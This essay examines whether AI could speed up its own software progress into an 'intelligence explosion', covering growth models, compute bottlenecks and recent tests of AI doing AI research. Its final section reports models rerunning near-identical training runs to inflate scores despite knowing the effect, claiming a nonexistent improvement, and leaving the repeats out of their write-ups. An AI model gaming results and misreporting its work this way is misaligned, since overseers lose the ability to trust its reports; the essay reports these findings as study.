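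Steady progress in automating research could still end in a sudden jump. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people need as long as before for the other 10%, research becomes ten times as fast. With 99% automated, it becomes a hundred times as fast, and automating the last 1% removes the limit set by human work. Tadepalli builds this into a model of AI research in which tasks depend on one another. Making an AI cheaper to run provides more copies for the tasks it can already do, but only new abilities reduce the share of tasks that need a person, so extra hardware alone doesn't remove the limit.

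### Can AI find the missing software?

The three critics doubted that faster machines would produce better programs. Once AI can do research, however, the link between hardware and software progress becomes much stronger, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. AI might even remove the software bottleneck without new chips, by finding better methods for the existing ones. Eth and Davidson call the resulting acceleration a "software intelligence explosion".

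In their toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the methods are efficient enough for the same hardware to run two such AIs. Each further doubling of efficiency needs more papers than the one before, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. But each doubling also doubles the number of AIs writing papers. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the number of AIs or the number of papers needed for each doubling.

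| Papers needed for successive doublings | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, 54 | 2 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | 2 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months | 0.8 months | 1.7 |

If each doubling of software requires three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down. If it requires one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and all the doublings fit within eight months, however many there are. Real progress would hit some physical limit before the doublings could continue indefinitely. The last column gives r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

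Because r also describes human research, economists can estimate it before AI takes over the research. Eth and Davidson collect central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under fixed limits) and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The plausible range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4. They raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because most of these studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers in this scenario would have no new hardware. Both adjustments are guesses, and the final range includes acceleration and slowdown.

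Software could improve dramatically even if progress slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months.

In a follow-up paper the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Chan and colleagues cite more recent estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

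### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad considers the intelligence explosion hypothesis extraordinary and thinks its defenders have not provided the evidence it needs. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the careless fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Keeping Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 took an 18-fold increase in research. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

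Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers proposed that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionally more intelligent system. His example was the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, whereas an average person's would have led to nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it gives no reason to think the proportion would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

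This is a fair criticism of Chalmers, but the chip figures don't support Thorstad as well as they seem to. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold increase in research is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. Discoveries became harder to make, but far too slowly to stop a feedback loop in which each doubling of the product also doubled the research.

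It is less certain that AI would form such a loop. Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. But whether improvement looks linear depends partly on the units used to measure it, as with Elo ratings. His objection is also weaker when efficiency gains are used to run more copies, since a company can run twice as many copies of a program that needs half the computation. More copies help only if there is useful work for them to do, however, and Thorstad rightly stresses that a single bottleneck would be enough to slow everything down.

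### Experiments need chips too

The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. The estimates of r come from a period when researchers had more hardware every year, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips.

Greenblatt's rough figures for language models, given in a reply under Greenblatt and Mallen's post, show how much this could matter. Software improves three- to fourfold a year, while the researchers' output of work grows 1.6-fold and their hardware fourfold. If the researchers deserve all the credit, r is log 3.5 divided by log 1.6, or about 2.7. But he also guesses that researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computing power. This implies that research effort grows with hardware to the power 0.4 and labour to the power 0.6. If the hardware then stops growing, what remains is

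r = 0.6 × log 3.5 / (0.4 × log 4 + 0.6 × log 1.6) ≈ 0.9

This is just under the threshold, and small changes to the guesses would push it above. Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only explosion is feasible at roughly 50%.

Economists describe the problem in terms of how easily labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff during that time. When the price of labour rose by 1% relative to computation, the companies used about 2.6% more computation per employee. They readily substituted one for the other, which suggests that a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

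But perhaps useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If so, each experiment has become more expensive even as computation has become cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, they found that labour could hardly replace experiments. If that is right, an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips would soon stall.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

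Even a modest dependence on chips limits how much software progress can accelerate. Under the formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30-fold, assuming that a 1% change in relative prices shifts the mix of labour and computation by about 0.83%. If it shifted the mix by only 0.5%, and both inputs started out equally important, the limit would be twofold. A 30-fold speedup would fit a year's progress into twelve days. METR thinks Anthropic has already reached about a twofold speedup.

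Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around a shortage of compute. Better methods reduce the compute each experiment needs, AI researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

However, predicting how a known method will scale is easier than recognising a new one, and a researcher limited to small experiments might have passed over the transformer. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each new generation of hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries to make at that scale, and that a fixed stock of chips would not.

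Training would also delay each round of improvement, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

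### How good is AI at AI research?

AI already does much of the routine work. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

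Newer models also help people more than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. However, the task has a clear score, and that kind of research suits AI.

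AI can also beat people at such tasks by itself. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one operation in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human version. Experts thought its strategy resembled that of the best humans "but executed better". The essay contrasts this with Muon, a training method that came from original human research and cut the time to train a small language model by 21%. AI is already removing the software bottleneck if it consists of many small inefficiencies, but if it is a lack of ideas like Muon or the transformer, AI has to be able to invent methods.

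*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested that ability directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, equivalent to running one chip for four months, and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent method devised by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced that method.

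Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their own reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. People therefore had to check everything, and checking would become a bottleneck if millions of AI models did research this way.

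The test covers one problem and two models, so it can't show how often AI succeeds at inventing methods in general. The standard is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already worked. Most human attempts to invent a better training method fail too, and no human team had to find one with the same budget. Still, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar outcome from two case studies on unpublished research questions. The agents completed the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected the agents' results.

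Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training. They did better on Owen and Bye's test but still fell short of the original result. Astra rebuilt part of the method without saying where it came from, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. In late 2026, AI models doing research lacked new ideas and also had trouble making a known one work.
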